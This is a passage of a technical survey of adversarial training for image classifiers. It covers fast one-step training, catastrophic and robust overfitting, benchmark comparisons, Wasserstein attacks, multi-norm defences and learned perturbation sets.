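PGD training attacks each batch of training images with N gradient steps, starting from either the original images or random points in the ball around them. It then computes one more gradient, with respect to the weights, to update the network. Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and PGD training computes N + 1 gradients per batch instead of the usual one. With the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, training takes about eight times as long as ordinary training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed the published code on their own hardware for *Fast is better than free*, and training took 83 hours.

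A single backward pass can compute the gradients for both the pixels and the weights. Ali Shafahi and colleagues used this in 2019 for "free" adversarial training, in which each pass updates both the perturbation and the weights. To let the perturbation build up, the method repeats each batch m times in a row (eight times on CIFAR-10) and divides the number of passes through the dataset by m. Each batch starts from the previous batch's final perturbation. If the repeats count as separate passes through the training data, or epochs, each epoch takes no longer than an ordinary one. But the method needed about 200 such epochs on CIFAR-10, which took more than 10 hours, and ImageNet took two days.

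### One step from a random start

FGSM takes a single attack step, so training with it computes only two gradients per batch. Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed this in 2014, but most researchers considered it ineffective because the trained networks withstood FGSM but not PGD. Wong and colleagues noticed that free training also takes full-size FGSM steps, yet its networks withstand PGD. One difference is that free training starts from a perturbation left over from other images instead of from zero. Such a perturbation should be no better than a random one, so they guessed that any non-zero start would work.

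Their method draws the initial change to each pixel uniformly from −ε to ε, takes one FGSM step of size α, clips the total change to that range and updates the weights. Florian Tramèr and colleagues had tried a random start in 2017, with a narrower choice of starting points and a smaller step. Over ten MNIST runs of each method, the new one averaged 86% accuracy under PGD with little variation, while the older one averaged 35% and varied widely between runs.

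Wong and colleagues added two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition in training ordinary networks quickly. A cyclic learning rate steadily increases the size of the weight updates from a small value to a maximum, then reduces it again, which cuts training from hundreds of epochs to tens. Mixed precision does much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which recent graphics cards process faster. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for networks trained with both techniques and tested against PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts.

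| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, start from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, 8 repeats | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
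| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The step size determines how many pixels end at the edge of the permitted range. A step of 8/255 moves a pixel to the edge only if its random start is on the same side of zero as the step, which happens half the time. A step of 10/255 moves 62.5% of pixels to the edge. A step of 16/255 moves all of them there, and robustness disappears as completely as it does with a zero start.

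Wong and colleagues called their method "as effective as" PGD training. It matched the 45.80% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 with a different network and a weaker test attack. But PGD training with the same speed-ups scored 4.6 percentage points higher than the best one-step result.

The one-step attack accounts for only a small part of the reduction from 83 hours. Reaching 45% accuracy under PGD took 6 minutes with one-step training and 17 minutes with seven-step training, a factor of 2.8. The rest of the reduction came from the faster training techniques and the change of network.

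On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in 12 hours on four graphics cards, partly by using smaller images early in training. It classified 43% of test images correctly under PGD at 2/255 and had a clean accuracy of 61%. Free training took 52 hours to reach the same accuracy under PGD, but its clean accuracy was 64%. At 4/255, the one-step method reached 30% and free training 31%. Smoothing had certified about 12% of ImageNet images at a radius comparable to 2/255.

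A weak training attack might produce networks that only appear robust, so Wong and colleagues also ran the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues on two small MNIST networks, one trained with a one-step attack and the other with PGD. Both had been trained for a radius of 0.3, but exact verification at that radius would have taken too long, so they used a radius of 0.1. The verifier proved 96.8% of test images safe for the one-step network and 96.7% for the PGD network.

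### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in the table come from what Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting. At first, one-step training makes the network more robust to PGD as well. Then, within an epoch or two, accuracy under PGD falls to zero, even on the training images. In a run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded, the network learned to defeat the training attack, FGSM, without becoming robust. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%.

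A stronger attack reveals the failure immediately. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on one batch of training images and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. Stopping early raised the zero-start network's final accuracy under PGD from 0% to 38.86%, but its clean accuracy was only 71%.

Wong and colleagues suspected that the training examples were too uniform. With a zero start, the network trains only on corners of the ball and may remain vulnerable elsewhere. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running ten-step PGD and then pushing each perturbation to a corner. Training on these corners gave 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so training only on corners is harmless if the corners are well chosen.

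They looked instead at how well one step can approximate the worst attack. FGSM finds the most harmful change if the loss is linear throughout the ball, so that its gradient is the same at every point. They measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby, which is 1 if the two directions agree and 0 if they are at right angles. During catastrophic overfitting, the average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the starting point was almost useless for predicting the gradient elsewhere in the ball.

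On this account, a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. With a step of 10/255, the typical change per pixel is about 7/255 instead of 8/255. In their experiments, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness did about as well as FGSM with the random start, with 45.35% accuracy under PGD compared with 45.60%. The random start also only delayed the failure to a larger radius, since it worked up to 9/255 but gave zero accuracy under PGD at 10/255.

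Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced catastrophic overfitting in a shallow network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise, and setting it to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find particular filters responsible for the overfitting in deep networks.

### Repairs and newer explanations

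Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty that grows as the gradients at neighbouring points diverge. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255. But it requires differentiating the gradient itself, so training takes about three times as long as FGSM training.

De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, achieved similar robustness without this extra computation. Their method, N-FGSM, draws noise from a range twice as wide as the ball, takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image and does not clip the result. Clipping would cancel part of the attack step whenever the noise and the step point the same way. With a radius of 8/255, the typical change per pixel is about 12/255, which is larger than with plain FGSM, yet training remains stable. Shortening the perturbation therefore cannot be the only way a random start helps. De Jorge and colleagues found that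 the noise keeps the loss smoother around each image, which makes the single step more accurate.

Catastrophic overfitting can also be temporary. Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, measured robustness every ten batches instead of once per epoch. Even a successful run with a random start suddenly lost its robustness, but recovered within a few batches. Recovery was less reliable in longer training. In 25 runs planned for 100 epochs, with a learning rate that drops in steps, every network collapsed before epoch 70. Li and colleagues therefore checked robustness every 20 batches and switched briefly to PGD training whenever it dropped. With this method, even FGSM with a zero start produced a robust network.

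Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, explains why training does not undo the damage by itself. In one run, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Pan then evaluated the network along straight lines from these average weights to the current ones. Along the paths that ended in collapsed weights, the network lost 69–77% of its robustness, but the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, so minimizing that loss does almost nothing to restore robustness.

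Pan's repair resets the weights to their running average when accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 percentage points below its best value. The repair is sensitive to this threshold. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy under attack of 50.61%, while a threshold of 10 points triggered the reset one epoch too late and led to 7.94%. The repair also needs a training method whose average weights stay robust, so it does not work with plain FGSM training. With a suitable method, none of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, but Pan notes that this result is statistically consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%.

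Other explanations concern what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share, such as wheels in cars and trucks. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the failure to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a trigger in its training data. These accounts may describe the same event at different levels, and none rules out the others.

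The evidence from ImageNet is harder to interpret. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, even with plain FGSM. In de Jorge and colleagues' experiments, plain FGSM produced slightly more robust models than the random-start method at both radii, so the ImageNet result of Wong and colleagues probably did not depend on the random start. At 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random-start method collapsed and plain FGSM did not, while de Jorge and colleagues found the opposite. ImageNet training takes too long to repeat many times, so chance may explain the disagreement.

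### Comparing one step with many

To compare methods fairly on CIFAR-10, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty of them in *FastAT Benchmark* and trained the same ResNet-18 with each for 100 epochs. They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks that needs no tuning and is usually stronger than PGD alone. The table gives means and standard deviations over three runs at 8/255.

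| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 77.66% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 94 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 43 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 49 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 117 |

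Pan and Yao gave all the fast methods weight averaging, so the last row appears to be the fair comparison. By that standard, the method of Wong and colleagues is about seven percentage points worse than PGD and much less predictable. On a wider network at 8/255, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) measured 35.77% accuracy under AutoAttack for the random start and 41.65% for N-FGSM. At 10/255, the random-start network had no robustness left.

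The broader idea that a one-step attack can be enough for training has held up better. LIET removes information about the correct label from the attack's starting point, and NuAT penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Both come within half a percentage point of PGD in less than half the time. Pan's method with the reset averaged 50.45%, nearly the same as PGD, in about an hour.

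A method that does well on CIFAR-10 can do poorly on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, NuAT fell to 14.41%, while PGD with weight averaging reached 26.90% and LIET reached 26.64%. Larger perturbations also favour PGD. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 30.65% for ten-step PGD training and 22.24% for the random-start method, even with early stopping. De Jorge and colleagues found that the gap between N-FGSM and PGD training also grows with the radius.

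One-step training also works for ℓ2 balls. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, stepped along the gradient itself instead of its sign. Training on a simplified version of ImageNet took 40 hours, compared with 128 hours for seven-step PGD. The one-step networks were more accurate than the PGD-trained ones under small perturbations and less accurate under large ones.

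### Robust overfitting

Ordinary image classifiers usually keep improving on new images, or at least do not get worse, when training continues after they fit the training set perfectly. Researchers therefore tend to train for as long as they can. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that this practice is harmful in adversarial training.

The researchers trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD for 200 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, the robust test error (the error on test images under PGD) dropped to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the error on attacked training images kept falling. The error on clean test images meanwhile improved slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so someone tracking only clean accuracy would have missed the overfitting.

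The same pattern appeared on four datasets and for both norms:

| Dataset | Norm | Radius | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| SVHN | ℓ2 | 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% |
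| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | see below | 63.0% | 94.8% |

For ℓ2 perturbations of CIFAR-10, stopping at the best point reduced the error from 31.1% to 28.4%. The effect looks far larger on ImageNet, but there Rice and colleagues continued the training of networks that others had released, and the results fluctuated strongly between epochs. (They give the ℓ2 radius for ImageNet as 76/255, 128/255 and 3 in different places.)

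In catastrophic overfitting, the network adapts to a weak training attack, and a stronger attack exposes this even on the training images. In robust overfitting, the network still withstands the training attack on the training images but withstands it less well on new ones, so only held-out images can reveal the problem. One-step training can suffer from either. When Rice and colleagues reduced its step size to 7/255 to prevent catastrophic overfitting, the robust error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8% during long training. A cyclic schedule of 50 epochs ended at 53.2%, so the short schedules used to save time can also prevent robust overfitting.

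### Remedies and early stopping

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means setting aside some training images, measuring robust error on them during training, and keeping the version of the network with the lowest error. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images set aside, Rice and colleagues obtained a robust test error of 46.9% for a ResNet-18. Choosing the version by its test error, which makes the result look better than it should, would have given 46.7%.

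They compared this with standard ways of reducing overfitting, searching for the best setting for each. Weight penalties discourage large weights. Cutout hides a square patch of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. Semi-supervised training adds 500,000 images that an ordinary classifier has labelled.

| Remedy | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
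|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 weight penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 weight penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Semi-supervised training | 40.2% | 47.1% |

When training ran to the end, none of these remedies beat early stopping. Combining them with early stopping made little difference, except with semi-supervised training, where the combination lowered the error to 40.2%. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent overfitting either, and their best results were worse than those from sudden cuts. Wider networks had lower robust error both at their best and at the end of training, but the gap between the two remained.

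Rice and colleagues also concluded that stopping PGD training early could match nearly all the gains that newer algorithms had reported over it. TRADES, a 2019 method that balances errors on clean and attacked images, had reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which seemed a substantial advance over PGD training. The team found that this figure came from a network saved soon after the learning rate dropped, and that further training raised the error to 50.6%. When they stopped PGD training early as well, with the same kind of network and the same test attack, the robust error was 42.3%.

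Weight averaging may be an exception. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it raised a PGD-trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.33% to 50.49%, even though the networks with and without averaging were both selected on held-out images. Some of this gain may only make up for a weak baseline, because the benchmark's network without averaging had 48.35% test accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 53.1% for the early-stopped ResNet-18 of Rice and colleagues.

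### Empirical robustness, data and compute

In Pan's comparison of November 2026, the best result for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a small network and no additional data was still about 50% under AutoAttack. The highest published figures come from much larger networks and datasets. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) reached 74%. *MeanSparse* (Amini and colleagues, 2024) raised this to 75.28% by suppressing small variations in the internal features of trained networks, and reached 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255, both records at the time. The networks of Wong and colleagues and of Rice and colleagues had reached 30% and 37% respectively on the same ImageNet benchmark in 2020, under PGD.

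Additional data has been important to this progress, as the semi-supervised result of Rice and colleagues suggested. The leading CIFAR-10 networks are now trained on up to hundreds of millions of images from generative models, compared with 50,000 images in the original training set. Pan and Yao warn that some of the generated images may closely resemble the test images, which would make the networks look more robust than they are.

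More computation alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of networks of different sizes and forecast that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, but they considered it impractical to get far beyond 74% by scaling. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that the 90% limit comes partly from invalid test images, which the attack has altered so much that people misclassify them too.

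The current record for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is more than twice the certified accuracy of the 2026 MTL-IBP network at the same radius.

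## Perturbations other than a single norm ball

Nearly all the methods described so far assume that the attacker's changes stay within one norm ball. In 2019 and 2020, Kolter's group tried three other kinds of perturbation set: balls that limit how far brightness moves across an image, unions of several norm balls, and sets that a generative model learns from examples. Adversarial training worked with all three, but proofs of robustness were harder to extend to them. Stronger attacks soon removed most of the robustness that adversarial training had reportedly achieved for the first kind.

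### What a norm leaves out

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that closeness in an ℓp norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. A one-pixel shift shows why it is not necessary. If a 224 × 224 colour picture with a white left half and a black right half is shifted one pixel to the right, hardly anyone would notice, but one column of pixels turns from white to black and another from black to white. The change has an ℓ∞ size of 1, the largest possible, and an ℓ2 length of about 37. An ℓ∞ ball large enough to include this shift includes every other image.

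According to *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022), even a change with a small norm can alter what people see, for instance by removing an important edge, and images from two different categories can lie very close together. If a certificate covers a change that alters the correct category, it guarantees that the network keeps an answer that is no longer right.

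### The cost of moving pixel mass

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, measured changes by the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. It treats brightness as mass that an attacker can move from pixel to pixel. Both images are first rescaled so that their values sum to 1. A transport plan Π then states how much mass, Πᵢⱼ, moves from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between the two pixels. The Wasserstein distance between images x and z is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one into the other:

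minimum over Π of ΣΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ, where row i of Π sums to xᵢ and column j sums to zⱼ

A Wasserstein radius of 0.1 lets the attacker move 10% of the mass by one pixel, or 5% by two. Shifting the black-and-white picture by one pixel changes it by a distance of 1. Lowering its contrast by 8/255 changes it by about 3.5, because 3% of the mass must move halfway across the image. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the shift is the larger change.

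### Projected Sinkhorn

After each step, PGD has to bring the image back into the perturbation set. For an ℓ∞ ball, it clips each value. For a Wasserstein ball, it has to find the image in the ball that is closest to the attacked image, along with a transport plan to prove that it is in the ball. For a single colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, the plan has more than a million entries, and solving for it exactly at every step would take far too long.

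Wong and colleagues adapted a shortcut that Marco Cuturi had introduced in 2013 for computing Wasserstein distances. They added an entropy term, which favours plans that spread mass over many routes:

minimize ½‖w − z‖² + (1/λ)·ΣΠᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ

The row and column constraints still apply, and the plan may cost at most ε. With the extra term, the best plan always has the form

Πᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ) · exp(−ψCᵢⱼ − 1) · exp(βⱼ)

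This leaves two unknowns per pixel and a single number ψ, which acts as a price on distance. The algorithm, projected Sinkhorn, adjusts them in turn until they settle:

1. Set α so that each pixel sends out exactly the mass it has in the original image.
2. Set β so that the mass arriving at each pixel matches the projected image, z = w − β/λ.
3. Raise ψ if the plan costs more than ε, and lower it if the plan costs less.

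The result lies inside the ball but is not the point closest to w. Wong and colleagues accepted this because any adversarial example the attack finds is still valid.

They also let mass move only within a 5 × 5 square around each pixel. This reduces the transport plan for one colour channel to about 25,600 entries and makes the computation grow linearly with image size. On CIFAR-10, a projection took 30 to 40 iterations of about 0.02 seconds each for a batch of 100 images, which was fast enough for adversarial training.

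| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Radius | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 98.9% | 0.5 | 50% |
| MNIST | Standard | 98.9% | 1.0 | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 94.7% | 0.01 | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 94.7% | 0.1 | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Certified for ℓ∞ at 2/255 | 66.3% | 0.1 | 61% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarially trained on Wasserstein attacks | 80.7% | 0.1 | 76% |

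The network certified for ℓ∞ perturbations lost only five percentage points, even though it had not been trained against Wasserstein attacks. On MNIST, turning every pixel fully black or white before classification hardly helped, although many regarded this as a simple cure for adversarial examples on that dataset.

### Stronger attacks

Two papers of 2020 showed that the attack was weak, so the trained networks were much less robust than they had seemed.

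In *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020), Hu, Salman and colleagues found that the definition of Wasserstein distance ignored differences in overall brightness, because it rescaled both images so that their pixel values summed to 1. Dividing every pixel of an MNIST image by 30 therefore left the distance at zero, but it made the adversarially trained network misclassify 86% of the test set. The researchers fixed this by requiring the total brightness to stay the same.

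Hu and colleagues also found that the attack clipped pixels brighter than white, which destroys mass and can push the image out of the ball. This rarely mattered in 2019, because the attack often used less than half of its budget. With a stronger attack, clipped images exceeded the budget by 50% on average, so the researchers built the brightness limit into the projection.

Their stronger attack took larger steps and followed the gradient instead of only its sign. The table shows its effect on the adversarially trained networks from 2019, with a budget that allows moving the mass of 100 average pixels by one pixel.

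| Dataset | 2019 attack | With larger steps | With larger steps along the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94% | 88% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82% | 55% | 20% |

Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, traced the weakness to projected Sinkhorn's approximate projection. They took two random vectors at a Wasserstein distance of 0.797 and projected one onto the ball of radius 1 around the other. The vector was already inside the ball, so a correct projection would have left it unchanged. Projected Sinkhorn moved it to a distance between 0.36 and 0.56 from the center, depending on the strength of the entropy term. In an attack, every projection therefore pulls the image back towards the original and undoes part of the last step.

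Wu and colleagues searched over transport plans instead of images. For a given penalty on distance, finding the best plan splits into a separate small problem for each pixel, so exact projection only requires finding the right penalty, which bisection does in about 15 rounds. They also built a projection-free attack based on the Frank–Wolfe method. Each iteration finds the plan within the distance limit that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear, then moves part of the way towards it.

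The following results are for standard networks. For each dataset, projected Sinkhorn has the best setting that did not cause numerical errors.

| Dataset | Radius | Accuracy under projected Sinkhorn | Accuracy under exact projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 65.6% | 3.4% |
| ImageNet (100 images) | 0.005 | 38.1% | 7.0% |

Better attacks also made adversarial training more effective. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.005, training with the Frank–Wolfe attack gave 56.8% accuracy under all the attacks, compared with 41.2% for training with projected Sinkhorn. On MNIST at a radius of 0.5, the figures were 59.7% and 0.6%. The 2019 paper had reported 76% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.1, 20 times as large as the one used here.

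Wu and colleagues also found that accurate Wasserstein attacks move only a few pixels. This contradicts an interpretation in the 2019 paper, where Wong and colleagues observed that the perturbations follow the shapes in an image and took this as a sign that the metric captures image structure. Wu and colleagues could reproduce the image-like patterns by strengthening the entropy term, which spreads the mass out.

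Training on Wasserstein attacks also did little to protect networks against the natural changes that had motivated it. Hu and colleagues tested their robust networks on shifted, rotated and blurred images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under mild blur was 69.5%, up from 35.1% for a standard network, but accuracy on images shifted by a tenth of their width fell from 94.5% to 84.0%. On MNIST digits rotated by 20 degrees, it fell from 91.9% to 79.1%. They attribute these results partly to adversarial training, which did not protect the networks at a large enough radius. They also note that moving mass only within 5 × 5 squares rules out any shift of more than two pixels.

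### Certificates for Wasserstein balls

Wong and colleagues tried to extend the convex relaxation to Wasserstein balls. Its final step carries over, since it only requires minimizing a linear function over the perturbation set, which a simplified version of projected Sinkhorn can do. But the relaxation also needs lower and upper bounds for each unit, and these are too loose. An average pixel in a 32 × 32 image holds about a thousandth of the mass, so a perturbation within a radius of 0.01 can empty about ten pixels into their neighbours. Any pixel could be among them, so each pixel's interval must cover almost its whole range, which makes the bounds useless from the first layer on.

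Randomized smoothing does not need such bounds. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (2019) used it for the first certified defence designed for Wasserstein perturbations. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applied the attack to time series, where this defence had only limited success. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (2021) represents the perturbation as a flow of mass between pixels, which makes the projection much easier. Its attack was about 160 times faster than that of Wong and colleagues, but it needed perturbations about 1.2 times as large.

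### Several norms at once

An attacker can also choose among norms. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks to withstand ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations, with radii of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10. None of these balls contains another. The ℓ1 ball limits only the sum of the absolute changes, so an attacker can change 12 values from 0 to 1, which the other two balls forbid. Training on one norm gives little protection against the others. A network trained on ℓ∞ attacks kept 50.7% accuracy against those attacks but only 16.0% against ℓ1 attacks.

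Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh had proposed two simple remedies in 2019. Both run a separate PGD attack for each of the three norms. The "max" method trains only on the most harmful result, and the "avg" method trains on all three. Maini and colleagues objected that each attack searches only its own norm ball, not the larger region that the three balls cover together.

Their alternative, multi steepest descent (MSD), combines the norms within a single attack. The norms differ in which step of a given size raises the loss fastest. If an input has two values and the gradient is (3, 4), an ℓ∞ step of size α changes both values by α. An ℓ2 step changes them by 0.6α and 0.8α, and an ℓ1 step puts the entire change on the second value. (In practice, the ℓ1 step changes several of the values with the largest gradients, because changing one at a time is too slow.) Each iteration of MSD works as follows:

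1. Compute the gradient at the current perturbation and take all three steps from there.
2. Bring each result back into its own ball.
3. Keep the result with the highest loss and continue from it.

The table shows accuracy under attack on the first 1,000 test images, with many kinds of attack for each norm. An image counts as correct in the "all attacks" rows only if every attack fails on it.

| Dataset | Attacks | Max | Avg | MSD |
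|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, radius 0.3 | 51.0% | 65.2% | 62.7% |
| MNIST | ℓ2, radius 2.0 | 61.9% | 60.1% | 67.9% |
| MNIST | ℓ1, radius 10 | 52.6% | 39.2% | 65.0% |
| MNIST | All attacks | 42.1% | 34.9% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, radius 0.03 | 44.9% | 42.5% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, radius 0.5 | 61.7% | 65.0% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1, radius 12 | 39.4% | 54.0% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | All attacks | 34.9% | 40.6% | 47.0% |

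Of the two simple methods, max did better on MNIST and avg did better on CIFAR-10, so neither is a safe choice for a new dataset. Both were also hard to tune on MNIST. Only a tenth of the settings tried for max gave more than 40% accuracy, while about 40% of those tried for MSD gave more than 50%.

Much of the difference on MNIST came from one gradient-free attack. Nearly all the networks kept more than 50% accuracy against gradient-based attacks. The networks trained with max and avg had learned filters that act as thresholds and hide the useful gradients. Athalye and colleagues had exposed this fault in other defences in 2018, but here it appeared in adversarially trained networks.

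### Later results for several norms

MSD's lead over max disappeared when Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, retrained the same type of CIFAR-10 network with each method and tested it with stronger attacks. They used the same radii except for ℓ∞, which they set to 8/255 (about 0.031). They measured time per epoch separately, while fine-tuning a network that was already robust to ℓ∞ attacks.

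| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under all attacks | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avg | 84.6% | 40.1% | 479 |
| Max | 80.4% | 44.0% | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1% | 43.9% | 306 |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 42.4% | 160 |

Max did nine percentage points better here than in the experiments of Maini and colleagues, even though the attacks were stronger. The earlier gap between max and MSD therefore probably arose because max is hard to tune. MSD is still faster, since it computes one gradient per step instead of three.

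Croce and Hein's own method, extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), is the fastest in the table. It uses either an ℓ1 or an ℓ∞ attack on each batch and never an ℓ2 attack. The idea comes from linear classifiers. Because their decision boundary is flat, a linear classifier that is robust throughout the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls is also robust throughout their convex hull, which includes every point on a straight line between the two balls. At the CIFAR-10 radii, this hull contains an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.6, more than the required 0.5, while the union of the two balls contains one of only about 0.2. Neural networks are not linear, but their ℓ2 robustness followed the same pattern in the experiments.

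A few epochs of E-AT can make an existing network more robust to attacks in several norms. Three epochs raised a large CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under all attacks from 8.1% to 51.2%. On ImageNet, one epoch raised an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50's accuracy under all attacks from zero to 21.7%, the first reported result for several norms on that dataset. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) reached 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet. It takes the images that a network classifies correctly under ℓ∞ attack and trains the network to give similar outputs for their ℓ∞- and ℓ1-attacked versions, so that it loses less of its existing robustness.

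All these figures are empirical. Croce and Hein had earlier derived guarantees for all ℓp norms at once, but only for small networks and fairly small radii. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) introduced CURE, the first framework for certified training against several norms. CURE certified many more images against the union of the norm balls than training on a single norm did.

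### Learning the set from examples

Nobody can write down a formula for all the ways in which fog or evening light changes a photograph, but it is possible to collect examples. In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) used pairs of images, an original and an altered version, to train a generative model that can alter other images in similar ways. The model is a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks:

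- The **encoder** sees both images of a pair and describes the alteration by a latent code, a list of a few hundred numbers. It outputs a normal distribution over codes instead of a single one.
- The **prior network** sees only the original x and outputs the mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) of the codes to expect for it.
- The **generator** g receives the original and a code z, and produces an altered image g(z, x).

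Training rewards the model for reproducing the altered image accurately and penalizes the encoder if its distribution strays from that of the prior network. The learned perturbation set is then

S(x) = { g(z, x) : z = μ(x) + u·σ(x), ‖u‖ ≤ ε }

The attacker may choose any u in an ordinary ℓ2 ball, so PGD and adversarial training work as before but act on u instead of the pixels. Wong and Kolter made the radius ε just large enough for the ball to contain the codes of all the alterations in a held-out set of pairs.

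Wong and Kolter required a learned set to have two properties. The "necessary subset" property is that the set contains a close approximation of each real alteration. Without it, robustness within the set would be weak evidence of robustness under real conditions. The "sufficient likelihood" property is that random samples from the set have a good chance of resembling real alterations, which makes them useful as training data. Wong and Kolter proved that a model has both properties if its training loss is low enough, and that the approximation error shrinks to zero as the loss approaches its theoretical minimum.

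Neither property prevents the set from also containing absurd images. Training controls an average over codes, and a function can have a small average but a very high peak. Wong and Kolter give the example of a spike of height a and width 2/a². Its area is 1/a, so as a grows, the average approaches zero while the peak rises without limit. An attacker looks for such peaks. Wong and Kolter preferred a set that is too large to one that is too small, because the latter would understate what an attacker can do.

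### Corruptions and lighting

For their main experiment, Wong and Kolter used CIFAR-10 images with 12 kinds of severe corruption, including motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. The "new corruptions" in the table are three further kinds not used in training. The last two columns give accuracy under PGD within the learned set. Half of the real corruptions have codes within a radius of 3.9, and three-quarters within 10.2.

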